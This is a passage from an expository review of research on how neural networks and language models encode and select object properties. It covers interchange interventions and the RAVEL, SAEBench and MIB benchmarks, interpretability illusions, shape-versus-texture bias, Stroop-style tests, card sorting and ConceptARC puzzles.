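Adding the blue and red terms leaves an extra circle and an extra blue, and the last term removes both. This works only if the familiar combinations are linked by shared colors or shapes. If red and blue objects were always squares or circles, and green and yellow objects were always triangles or stars, each color would appear with two shapes and each shape with two colors, but no sum of familiar vectors would give a red triangle.

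The theorem applies to a classifier attached to a representation that is already additive, so it doesn't show that less variety of training data is needed to produce such a representation. In the experiments with networks trained from scratch, strong additivity appeared only when training covered most of the combinations.

### From small networks to large models

Uselis and colleagues also tested large image models that other researchers had trained. They estimated one vector for each colour, shape and so on, using two combinations per value, and then used these vectors to classify new combinations. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. Accuracy was above 90% for some properties, but no model reached the perfect score that full additivity would allow. In separate tests, trained probes also did better when their training covered more combinations. These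 models are several years old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current models, but the results show that partial additivity is not limited to toy networks.

The 75% threshold is less likely to carry over to large models trained on web images. The combinations in a three-by-three grid are clearly defined, but objects on the web have an open-ended number of properties, and most combinations are rare or absent. Uselis and colleagues found that most adjective-noun pairs never occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, and give "melted apple" as an example of a rare or missing pair. If large models needed three quarters of all combinations, they could hardly generalise at all, so either some combinations matter much more than others or broad training helps in a way that a small grid cannot reproduce. However, realistic images may also make generalisation harder,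 since all the methods Schott and colleagues tested did markedly worse as the pictures became more realistic.

Small experiments are most useful for refuting general claims. Hermann and Lampinen's networks show that training need not remove an irrelevant property, and that a property can become harder to decode even when it predicts the answer perfectly. Mante's network shows that a network can ignore a signal that is fully present. One clear case is enough to establish each point, but not to show how common the behaviour is in large models.

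Training a language model also differs from these tasks because a property that is irrelevant to one prediction can matter for another. The next word sometimes depends on an object's colour and sometimes on its shape. The tasks with a cue are the closest parallels, but in text any earlier phrase can be the cue, and nobody marks where it is. Mante's and Flesch's networks handle such a cue in very different ways. Mante's keeps the irrelevant property and Flesch's compresses it, but both produce the right answers. To find out which is closer to what a given language model does, researchers have to change a property inside the model and see what happens to the output.

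## Changing one property and checking that the others stay

A language model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". Suppose a researcher also runs it on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the representation at "Tokyo". She then runs the first prompt again, but replaces one feature of the representation at "Paris" with its value at "Tokyo". If the feature carries the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". She also makes the same replacement when running the model on "People in Paris speak". If the feature carries only the continent, the answer should still be "French".

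Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*. It gives the feature a value that the model computes for some text, whereas erasing a property can leave the network with activations that no input would produce. The example comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which used thousands of such cases to compare methods of finding features.

### Cause and isolation

Huang and colleagues score a feature in two ways. *Cause* is the share of replacements after which the model gives Tokyo's value for the target property. *Isolation* is the share after which it still gives Paris's value for another property, averaged over all the other properties. The overall score is

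$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$$

Neither the cause score nor the isolation score means much alone. If Paris and Tokyo differ in every property and the model answers correctly when left alone, replacing the whole representation of Paris with that of Tokyo would ideally give a cause score of 100% and an isolation score of 0%. Changing nothing would give the reverse, so the average is 50% in both cases. This baseline follows from Huang and colleagues' definitions, but they do not report it. The model they tested answered 94–97% of the prompts correctly, so changing nothing would in practice average 47–49%.

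The four coloured shapes show that a good feature should let us change one property without changing the other. In the code that spreads both properties over both neurons, the red square is (2, 0) and the blue circle is (−2, 0). If we replace the red square's first activation with the blue circle's, we get (−2, 0), so the shape changes along with the colour. Replacing the second activation changes nothing, because both are zero. But the sum of the two activations encodes colour, and their difference encodes shape. If we change the sum from 2 to −2 and keep the difference at 2, we get (0, −2), which is the blue square.

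### Searching for the right directions

In a real model nobody knows the right directions in advance. *Distributed alignment search* finds them by training on interventions:

1. Choose a number of directions, all at right angles to one another, and start them at random.
2. Replace the part of Paris's representation that lies along these directions with the corresponding part of Tokyo's. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions, the new representation is
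$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{Paris}} + P\,(h_{\text{Tokyo}} - h_{\text{Paris}})$$
3. Let the model finish its computation, and compare its answer with "Asia".
4. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to make "Asia" more likely, leaving the model's own weights alone. Repeat with many pairs of cities.

This training rewards only changing the target property, so a search for the continent could find directions that carry everything about a city, since replacing those also produces "Asia". Huang and colleagues therefore added a multi-task version, which also trains on prompts about the other properties and rewards keeping those answers the same.

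They tested the methods on Llama2-7B, an open language model from 2023, with five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, occupations and physical objects. The objects have a colour, a size, a texture and a biological category, so this part of the test comes close to Locke's examples. The model has only read about the objects, and the prompts ask what colour a thing usually is. All the interventions changed the representation at the last token of the entity's name. The table gives the average scores, first for entities the method had not trained on, then for familiar entities in new prompts.

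| What the method replaces | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (calculated, not measured) | about 50 | about 50 |
| The whole representation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Elements of a sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from an adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neurons chosen by training on interventions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
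| The same, with multi-task training | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same, with multi-task training | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These results are modest compared with changing nothing. On average, the sparse autoencoder does not beat that baseline, and it fails in two different ways. For a city's language, replacing the chosen dictionary elements did very little, changing the answer in only 5% of cases and preserving the other properties in 92%. For a city's country, it changed the answer in 70% of cases but preserved the other properties in only 40%. The autoencoder is also at a disadvantage because the model receives an imperfect reconstruction of the representation instead of the original.

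Even replacing the whole representation falls short of 50, probably partly because the replacement misses some of the information about Paris. The representations of later words may already contain information from "Paris" that was added in earlier layers, and a name of several tokens has information stored at each of them.

Multi-task training helps by improving isolation, though it lowers the cause score. For unseen cities, ordinary search scored 73% on cause and 51% on isolation, while multi-task training scored 57% and 90%. Changing the features found with multi-task training therefore usually left the other properties alone, but it often failed to change the target property.

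The subspaces were not always small, either. Huang and colleagues obtained high scores with about 4% of the available dimensions, but most properties scored higher with 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions. A subspace that takes up half the representation is much larger than the single consistent direction of the linear representation hypothesis.

For colour, multi-task search did much worse overall on objects it had not trained on. On familiar objects in new prompts, it scored 62% on cause and 83% on isolation. On unseen objects, it scored 87% on isolation but only 20% on cause, which gives a score of 53, barely above the baseline. The method had about 200 objects from which to learn 12 colours, so it is hard to tell whether Llama 2 lacks a general colour feature or the search had too few examples to find one.

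For verbs, the multi-task search was no better than changing nothing. On unseen verbs it scored 49.5 and changed the target property in only 9% of cases. This is to be expected, because most of the properties tested have a different value for every verb. Paris and Rome are both in Europe, so a method can learn about "Europe" from one and apply it to the other. But "went" is the past tense of only one verb, so the method can't learn it from another.

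The benchmark also compares reading a property with changing it. In the seventh layer, linear probes read the biological category of unseen objects with 90% accuracy, but replacing the directions found by an adversarial probe changed the model's answer about category in only 31% of cases. Elazar and colleagues' erasure experiments had also suggested that how accurately a probe reads a property is a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

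### Which properties come apart

In Llama 2, a city's language separates well from its continent but not from its country, and its latitude does not separate well from its longitude. Huang and colleagues found the same pairs hard to separate with all five methods that trained on labels or interventions.

The isolation score alone would not have shown this. For a city's language, multi-task search had an isolation of 86%, averaged over five other properties. The average loss of 13.6 points adds up to 68 points across the five. If all of that fell on the country, the replacement would disturb the country in 68% of cases, more often than it changed the language (52%). A good average can therefore hide a complete failure to separate one pair of properties, which would show up in that pair's own score.

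The fault could lie with the properties, the model or the method, and the difficult pairs differ in this respect.

Multi-task search separated country from continent much better than it separated country from language, even though a city's country determines its continent. Giving Paris the country of Tokyo and keeping it in Europe produces a combination that no city has. A model that worked out the continent from the country would then answer "Asia", and the test would count this as an error although the reasoning is correct. Perhaps Llama 2 stores the continent separately, or has already worked it out by the layer where the replacement happens. In either case, an intervention can separate two properties inside a network even when one implies the other in the world, as "red" implies "coloured" in Geach's example.

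A city's country determines its continent and, with few exceptions, its language. A search trained on typical cities may therefore find a feature for the country and use it to change the language. It would help to include pairs of cities that share a language but not a country, such as Paris and Geneva, or a country but not a language, such as Geneva and Zurich. If the search still found no separate features for country and language with such pairs, that would be much better evidence that the model itself combines the two.

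Correlation does not explain the failure with latitude and longitude, which Huang and colleagues describe as the least correlated of the pairs they discuss. Both answers are numbers in the same format, so the model may use some of the same features to produce them. There may also have been little for a linear method to find, since probes in the seventh layer correctly predicted latitude for only 18% of unseen cities and longitude for 13%.

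The five methods agree, so one badly chosen training objective is unlikely to explain the pattern. But all five replace linear parts of the representation, at the last token of the name and in one layer at a time. If the model spreads a property over several tokens or layers, they would all miss it. The choice of layer also affects the result. For a city's country, isolation rose from about 0.5 in the eighth layer to 0.8 in the sixteenth, so the model separates the properties gradually as it processes the name.

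### Newer models and better dictionaries

*SAEBench* repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from 2024, with three properties of cities and three of Nobel laureates. It chose dictionary elements by training on interventions instead of using a linear classifier, which is a fairer test of the autoencoders. Its upper reference point, a multi-task search combined with a trained mask, scored 0.87. That is equivalent to 87 on the scale used for Llama 2, far above that model's 60.1, but the difference does not measure progress because *SAEBench* tested fewer properties and left out latitude, longitude and anything about verbs.

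The *Matryoshka* design scored best among the autoencoders at the usual sparsity of 20 to 200 active elements. It trains nested dictionaries so that a small set of general elements has to work without the more specific ones. Scores on this test tended to be higher when more than 400 elements were active, which fits the worry about sparsity that feature absorption raises.

*SAEBench* added a test with a close relative of the red squares and blue circles. It trains a probe to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so the probe learns a mixture of profession and gender. It then sets the dictionary elements most closely connected with gender to zero, and measures how well the probe identifies professions when all four combinations are present. The score is the share of the possible improvement:

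$$\frac{\text{accuracy after removal} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy of an unbiased probe} - \text{accuracy before}}$$

If removal raised accuracy from 65% to 80% and an unbiased probe reached 95%, the score would be 0.5. The Matryoshka design did best here too, and it generally improved with a larger dictionary, while most other designs got worse. One would expect this pattern if larger dictionaries replace a general element for gender with many specific ones. The test measures a probe's answers rather than the model's, so it gives evidence about whether a dictionary separates properties, but not about what the model uses.

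Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared dictionaries with the plain neurons they are supposed to improve on. They tested the continent, country and language of cities in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the prompts asked about the property they had changed, so changing nothing again scores about 50. These are the scores in the best layer, as percentages:

| What the method replaces | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
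|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Selected neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Selected dictionary elements | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| The whole representation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

The dictionary elements did no better than neurons, and for country they did worse in both models. This is consistent with *SAEBench*, which ranks autoencoders against one another. Mueller and colleagues used publicly available autoencoders, none with the Matryoshka design, so a better dictionary might do as well as neurons.

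Continent was again the easiest property to change on its own. For country and language, the trained directions scored only 10 to 14 points higher than replacing the whole representation. Both models thus show some separation, but less than the example of Paris and Tokyo suggests. Both are also small models from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how cleanly the largest current models separate the same properties.

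### How the model picks out the property it needs

These interventions also provide evidence of selecting. If replacing Paris's language with Tokyo's changes the answer about language but not the answer about the continent, then the answer about the continent does not depend on the language, as Berkeley's test requires. In Llama 2, the best features for a city's language passed this test only in part. Intervening on them changed the language answer as intended 52% of the time (the cause score) and left answers about other properties unchanged 86% of the time (the isolation score).

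The order of the words narrows down where the selection can happen. Models such as Llama 2 read from left to right, so the representation at a word cannot depend on the words after it. In "Paris is in the continent of" and "Paris is a city where people speak", the representation at "Paris" is therefore identical. The model cannot have compressed the irrelevant properties there, because it has not yet received the question. In this respect it resembles Mante's recurrent network more than Flesch's rich networks, which compressed the irrelevant position. (If the question comes first, as in "People in Paris speak", the model could in principle compress the rest.)

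In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues investigated the later steps. They stopped the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, from drawing on chosen earlier words in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. Blocking the words that specify the relation, such as "is in the continent of", lowered the probability most in earlier layers, while blocking the name of the entity lowered it most in later ones.

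They concluded that recall has three stages. The early layers add many facts about the entity to the representation at the entity's name, including facts that aren't needed to answer the prompt. Information about the question then reaches the last position. Finally, attention in the later layers extracts the required property from the entity's representation. This is consistent with the idea that an attention layer can let some directions through and block others, depending on what the last position already contains.

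Blocking attention shows when the model needs a word, but not how precisely it extracts a property. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda gave a less tidy account in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), which studied *attention heads*, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Some heads mostly promoted facts about the entity regardless of the question, others mostly promoted plausible answers to the question regardless of the entity, and a third group responded to both. The model adds these contributions to those from its other layers, and the correct answer comes out highest because several sources promote it.

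Invented numbers make the idea concrete. For "Paris is in the continent of", the contributions might be:

| Possible answer | From "Paris" | From "continent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| French | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Asia | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The language still reaches the output, but "French" scores lower than "Europe". If we changed the language to Japanese, "Japanese" would receive 2 instead and the answer would still be "Europe", so the model passes Berkeley's test. But it passes with a margin of 2, and if it associated Paris with French strongly enough, it could answer "French" instead. Selection by addition is therefore a matter of degree, unlike selection in the geometer's proof, and a test that records only the model's top answer would not show how close the other answers came.

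Models can also select by position. Mueller and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions such as what colour a box is, with the answer stated in the prompt and four lettered colours to choose from. They proposed that the model first computes the correct option's position, from one to four, and then looks up the letter at that position. To test this, they replaced the feature for the position with its value from another prompt, which had a different correct position and different letters. If the proposal is right, the model should answer with the letter at the new position in the original prompt. When the feature was found with distributed alignment search, this happened in 91–100% of cases in the best layer of each of three models. This shows that a model can represent which item to use separately from the item itself, although the selection here is among items in a list rather than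 properties of one thing.

### Changes that work through dormant pathways

An intervention can produce the right answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). A three-neuron network, similar to one in their paper, can illustrate it.

Suppose three neurons have activations (1, 0, 1) for a red object and (−1, 0, −1) for a blue one. Later layers do not use the first neuron. They add twice the second activation to the third, and output "red" if the result is positive and "blue" if it is negative. The second neuron is dormant (always zero), so the third alone determines the output.

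Suppose we replace the part of the red object's representation that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the blue object's part. The first two activations add up to 1 for red and −1 for blue, so each falls by 1, giving (0, −1, 1). The output is 1 − 2 = −1, so the network answers "blue". The direction therefore has a perfect cause score, even though the neuron that normally determines the answer has not changed. The intervention took colour information from a neuron that does not affect the output and used it to activate a neuron that is normally inactive.

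Replacing only the part of the direction that later layers read exposes the problem. Here that part is the second neuron, which is zero both before and after the replacement, so the replacement has no effect. Testing for isolation would not expose the problem if the network handled shape elsewhere, and neither would testing on new objects, because the trick works for anything red or blue.

The risk is greatest in the wide vectors that a transformer computes inside each layer. These are often four times as long as the vector that the model passes to the next layer, so at least three quarters of their directions have no effect on later computation. The interventions on Llama 2 changed the vector that the model passes between layers. Later layers receive everything from that position through this vector, so fewer of its directions are certain to have no effect, but some could still be dormant.

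Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how they trained and evaluated their directions, and that some intuitively good explanations would count as illusions under their definition. The reply is right that an unread component is not a fault in itself. In the example, the ordinary step from blue to red is (2, 0, 2), half of which lies in a neuron that nothing reads. Replacing that direction is still a fair test, because replacing the third neuron alone gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues' objection doesn't discredit the method, but a high cause score is incomplete evidence until someone has checked the route by which the replacement affects the output.

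In the philosophical literature, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) draws a similar distinction by listing three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. The direction (1, 1, 0) fails the second condition, because although it carries information about colour and changing it makes the network give a wrong answer, the network does not use it without intervention.

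### Mappings that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search lets the researcher choose new coordinates for a representation before replacing part of it. The test becomes too easy to pass if the researcher has enough freedom in that choice.

Suppose a layer contains a single number: 1 for the red square, 2 for the red circle, 3 for the blue square and 4 for the blue circle. Like Locke's language with a separate name for everything, it gives each object its own number. Later layers use a table to look up the answer to any question about the object. Replacing the red square's number with the blue circle's changes both colour and shape. But a researcher could first translate each number into a pair, so that 1 becomes (red, square) and 4 becomes (blue, circle). She then replaces "red" with "blue", translates (blue, square) back into 3, and lets the network continue. It answers "blue" and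 "square". The cause and isolation scores are both perfect, although the researcher's translation separated the properties, not the network.

Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2025. As Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem, if the mapping can be any reversible function, then every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. The main conditions are that the network is large enough and that its layers lose almost no information. According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues found the required mappings very hard to learn in practice. But Sutter and colleagues also report a case where a learned mapping fitted an algorithm perfectly to a language model with random weights, which makes it hard to maintain that a good fit reveals what a model has learned.

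One response is to allow only linear mappings, as distributed alignment search does. No linear mapping can separate two properties that share a single number. Linear searches can also fail on real models, which makes a success more informative. Mueller and colleagues looked for a feature that holds the carried 1 when a model adds two numbers. Replacing the feature's value in 17 + 25 with its value in 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search got this kind of case right at most 65% of the time in Llama 3.1, and no method did better than chance in Gemma 2. Either these models do not add by carrying a 1, or they do not represent it linearly.

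But a linear mapping also has a lot of freedom when there are many dimensions. In the code with one neuron per object, suppose later layers read colour with the weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and shape with (1, −1, 1, −1). If we replace the red square's part along the colour direction with the blue circle's, (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (½, −½, ½, ½). The readouts are −1 for colour and 1 for shape, so the network outputs "blue" and "square". A memorised list therefore again achieves perfect cause and isolation.

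Llama 2 has 4,096 dimensions for a few hundred entities of each kind, so the same could happen there. For familiar entities, Huang and colleagues' probes predicted every property with at least 99% accuracy. This included the past tense of verbs, which they could not predict at all for unseen verbs. That is a good reason to trust the scores for unseen entities more than those for unseen prompts, even though they are lower.

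The linear restriction may also exclude representations that some networks use. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, although they know of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

Their own reply to the theorem does not depend on linearity. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some mapping gives interventions the effects the algorithm predicts, because a researcher can then use the mapping to control the network. But they deny that every such mapping *explains* what the network does. A good explanation should also predict the network's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to construct the mapping. If we add a green square to the network with numbered objects and call it 5, the researcher's table has no entry for 5, so it predicts nothing about the new object. If the network instead had one direction for shape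 and others for colour, a mapping learned from red and blue objects could identify the new object as a square.

This makes prediction the deciding test, and some evidence suggests that features found by intervention can pass it. Geiger and colleagues cite later work by Huang in which features located with linear mappings helped to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task. In one such version, the question is still whether a price lies between two numbers, but the price is given in a different currency.

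## Behavioural tests of attending to one property

Interchange interventions require access to a model's activations, and the companies behind most leading models don't give outsiders that access. But anyone can vary the input. If a picture shows the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, a model that answers "cat" classified it by shape, and one that answers "elephant" classified it by texture. This applies Berkeley's test by changing the object instead of the network.

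### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 such pictures with style transfer, a technique that redraws one image in the texture of another. They started from objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly on their own. People and networks then sorted the combined pictures into 16 categories, and the instructions to the people favoured neither property. The score is the *shape bias*:

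$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape or the texture}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. For the networks, all trained on the photo collection ImageNet, it was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

A network's shape bias means little without its accuracy, because the score leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture. A network that gives 20 shape answers, 5 texture answers and 75 wrong ones has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that gives 80 shape answers and 20 texture answers.

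The preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. On ImageNet, its top five guesses included the correct label 70.0% of the time. They then replaced the texture of every training picture with that of a random painting. When trained and tested on the new pictures, the small-patch network scored 10.0% on the same measure, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. Training on these pictures also raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. As in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with redundant properties, what the network relied on depended on what helped it classify its training pictures.

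A network can have a low shape bias without having discarded shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that later studies found that shape information can still be present in the layers before the final classifier.

### Telling a model which property to use

Unlike a classifier such as ResNet-50, a vision-language model can receive the instruction "go by the shape". Usually, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a language model processes these together with the text of the question.

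Gavrikov and colleagues gave many such models the pictures from Geirhos and colleagues. With a neutral question and a list of answers, the models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. CLIP, the encoder that many of them use, scored about 60% on its own. Instructions to go by shape or by texture changed the results only a little. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the most effective wordings lowered the shape bias to 49% or raised it to 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Another language model had searched for some of these wordings using the same pictures, so the range may be narrower on new ones.

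People can't fully switch from shape to texture either. In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people's shape bias fell only to about 70% when they were told to ignore the shape and name the texture.

The effect of instructions is also evidence about what the encoder keeps. In most of these models the encoder never receives the instruction, so it produces the same vectors whichever instruction is given. If changing the instruction changes the answer from "cat" to "elephant", those vectors must have carried information about both. This is a rare case in which behaviour alone can show that part of a network has kept information about a property.

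It is harder to say what the language model does with the property it doesn't report. Gavrikov and colleagues found that three models gave one answer nearly all the probability, and concluded that they effectively disregard the other property. A high probability alone is weak evidence for this, because the last step of the calculation, which turns scores into probabilities, exaggerates differences. Scores of 10 for "cat" and 5 for "elephant" become probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%, even though the elephant texture contributed a good deal. Better evidence is that one model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, ranked something other than the conflicting property as the second most likely answer in 70.7% of cases.

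All these models date from early 2024 or before, so the percentages say little about current ones.

### Words in the wrong ink

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as RED when it is printed in blue. Combining ten colour words with ten inks gave 90 images in which the word and the ink conflicted. CLIP matched 97.8% of these to the right written word, but only about 20% to the right ink.

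When the letters were scrambled so that they no longer spelled a colour, CLIP named the ink in about 78% of its answers. CLIP can therefore represent the colour of letters. With a real colour word, its image vector might carry less information about the ink, or the comparison with captions might give the word more weight. Both would produce the same answers, so the answers alone can't show which explanation is correct.

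The accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model from 2024, depended heavily on how the question was worded. It named the ink colour correctly in 60.0% of the conflicting images when the prompt simply asked for it, but in only 31.1% when a longer prompt told it to ignore the written word. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn attention to it, although the two prompts differ in other ways. Across nine more wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. The best result shows that the model could report the ink colour, but a researcher who tried only one of the worse prompts might have wrongly concluded that it couldn't.

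Two studies of internal representations help to explain such results. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B reliably encodes the written word, the letter colour and the background colour, but the word is more prominent than the letter colour. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared questions about shape with questions about colour. Each question made the objects' vectors reflect the property it asked about more strongly, though shape influenced the vectors more than colour did under both questions. This looks like a mild form of the compression in Flesch's rich networks.

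### Sorting cards under a hidden rule

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the participant has to work out which property to use. Each card shows one to four copies of a shape in some colour, and the participant matches it to one of four reference cards. The rule is to match by colour, by shape or by number. The only feedback is "correct" or "incorrect", and after a run of correct answers the rule changes without notice. Psychologists are especially interested in *perseverative errors*, in which the participant keeps using the old rule.

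Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave a 64-card version to three models and 30 people. The rule changed after ten correct answers in a row. These are the averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the three:

| | Rules completed | Perseverative errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, immediate answer | 0.1 | 3.1 | 24.5 |
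| Text, immediate answer | 0.5 | 15.9 | 22.9 |
| Images, step-by-step reasoning | 4.8 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Text, step-by-step reasoning | 5.0 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| People (images) | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.8 |

A model that performs so badly that it never finds a rule makes the fewest perseverative errors, because it has no old rule to keep using. Even a perfect participant will usually make one such error at each unannounced rule change. With text and step-by-step reasoning, the model made 6.3 perseverative errors over five changes, close to the five or so expected from a perfect participant.

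The text version is an easier test of abstraction than the image version, because a description such as "two red circles" already separates number, colour and shape into different words. The model only has to select the relevant property, whereas with images it also has to extract the properties. A model that reasons step by step can also write down "the rule is now colour" and refer back to it, so some of the selecting may happen in the written text.

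*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its harder version added background colour as a fourth possible rule. Participants completed a rule by giving five correct answers in a row. Their score was five divided by the number of cards this took, so one error before the run gave 5/6, or 0.83. Eleven people averaged 0.78, or 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, which the models always could. More models reached the human range on this test than on the study's other two tests, of pattern completion and spatial memory.

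The weaker models still had trouble with images. They made most of their errors after they had found the right rule, either by drifting away from it or by returning to a rule that the feedback had already excluded. An automatic note of the current guess and feedback seemed to help in the harder image version, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found much weaker performance on a text-only test. All the models it tested were well below human accuracy, and they did not make fewer perseverative errors as they gained experience with a new rule. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since Hao's results depended so much on the prompt, but neither supports a general claim that language models can or can't switch rules.

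A related study shows that an agent can complete tasks without selecting only the relevant option. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave AI agents several groups of interchangeable software tools and silently changed which group worked. The problem has the same form as attending to one property of an object, with tool groups in place of properties. GPT-5.5 usually completed its tasks, even when the working group was one that had never worked before (87% of turns), but it often called other groups as well as the right one. Card sorting doesn't allow this, because the participant can choose only one card. An instruction to reuse whatever had just worked, and to switch after a failure, raised GPT-5.5's average score for keeping to the right group from 0.14 to 0.86.

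### Puzzles in which the property is the answer

In Mikhail Bongard's problems, the solver sees two sets of pictures and must say what distinguishes them. One set might show only large figures and the other only small ones, while shape and position vary. The solver has to find the relevant property and also recognise it in each picture.

Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, tested these two abilities separately by having their system classify pictures when given the correct rule and also solve problems from scratch. If a model does badly even when given the rule, finding the rule can't be its only difficulty. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that results from several groups point to vision as the main difficulty, including those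 of Wüst and colleagues (2024), who tested vision-language models on Bongard problems. *RuleForge* (2026) also requires a model to construct new scenes that follow the rule, which makes it harder to succeed with a vague rule that happens to sort the given pictures.

Beger and colleagues tested three 2025 models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The researchers gave the models the grids as images or as text with a number for each colour, and asked them for both the rule and the answer.

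When given text, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people, who saw images. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on something the designers had not intended. The share was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people, although the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers.

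In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often, sort them by their code numbers and choose the second. Suppose a row has the codes 2, 4 and 7. Each occurs once, so both rules give 4. For the row 7, 2, 4, the intended answer is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 4. The numbers were arbitrary labels, so a solver that had understood the puzzle would still choose the middle colour if they were swapped.

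The comparison shows that the models had found the intended property less often than the score suggested. People who saw images could not have made this mistake, because their puzzles contained no numbers, but they might take such shortcuts too if they had the same text.

With images, the scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. Even with programming tools, o3 got only 29.2% of the answers right, but it stated the intended rule in 40.0% of the puzzles. Gemini got 5.8% right and stated the intended rule in 23.5%. The models repeatedly misjudged the size of the grid, which would make an answer wrong even if the rule was right.

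Beger and colleagues found that the answers followed from the stated rules in over 90% of the cases they examined. This makes the rules useful evidence of how a model reached its answer, but a model could also find an answer in some other way and then state a rule that fits it. Testing the model on new inputs for which two rules give different answers, such as the row 7, 2, 4, would be a stronger check.

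### Ten questions per rule

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a check by generating 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They gave the grids as text to open-weight models, including several from 2026. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

If the model had either applied the right rule perfectly or got every grid wrong in each puzzle, both percentages would have been about 63%. If its errors had been spread randomly across all the grids, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. The real results lie between the two, so for many puzzles the model probably used a rule that worked on only some grids, or used the right rule but made mistakes applying it. It did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and worst on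 counting (33%) and judging whether things are the same or different (36%). The study did not test the strongest commercial models, which may not have these weaknesses.

A much smaller network, trained on the puzzles themselves, did far better with more examples. It solved 17.6% of the test grids with three examples per puzzle and 77.4% with 24. With 24 examples, it got all ten test grids right in 58.3% of the puzzles. More examples exclude more of the unintended rules, but they also give the network more practice.

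Mondorf and colleagues also took each model's representation after the last example and measured how often two puzzles with a shared characteristic were closer together than two without it. Chance is 50%. In the best layer of Qwen3.5-27B, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. It fell only to 71.6% when they compared puzzles that looked alike. For puzzles that used the same way of choosing which objects to change, such as picking those inside a box, it was 57.7%.

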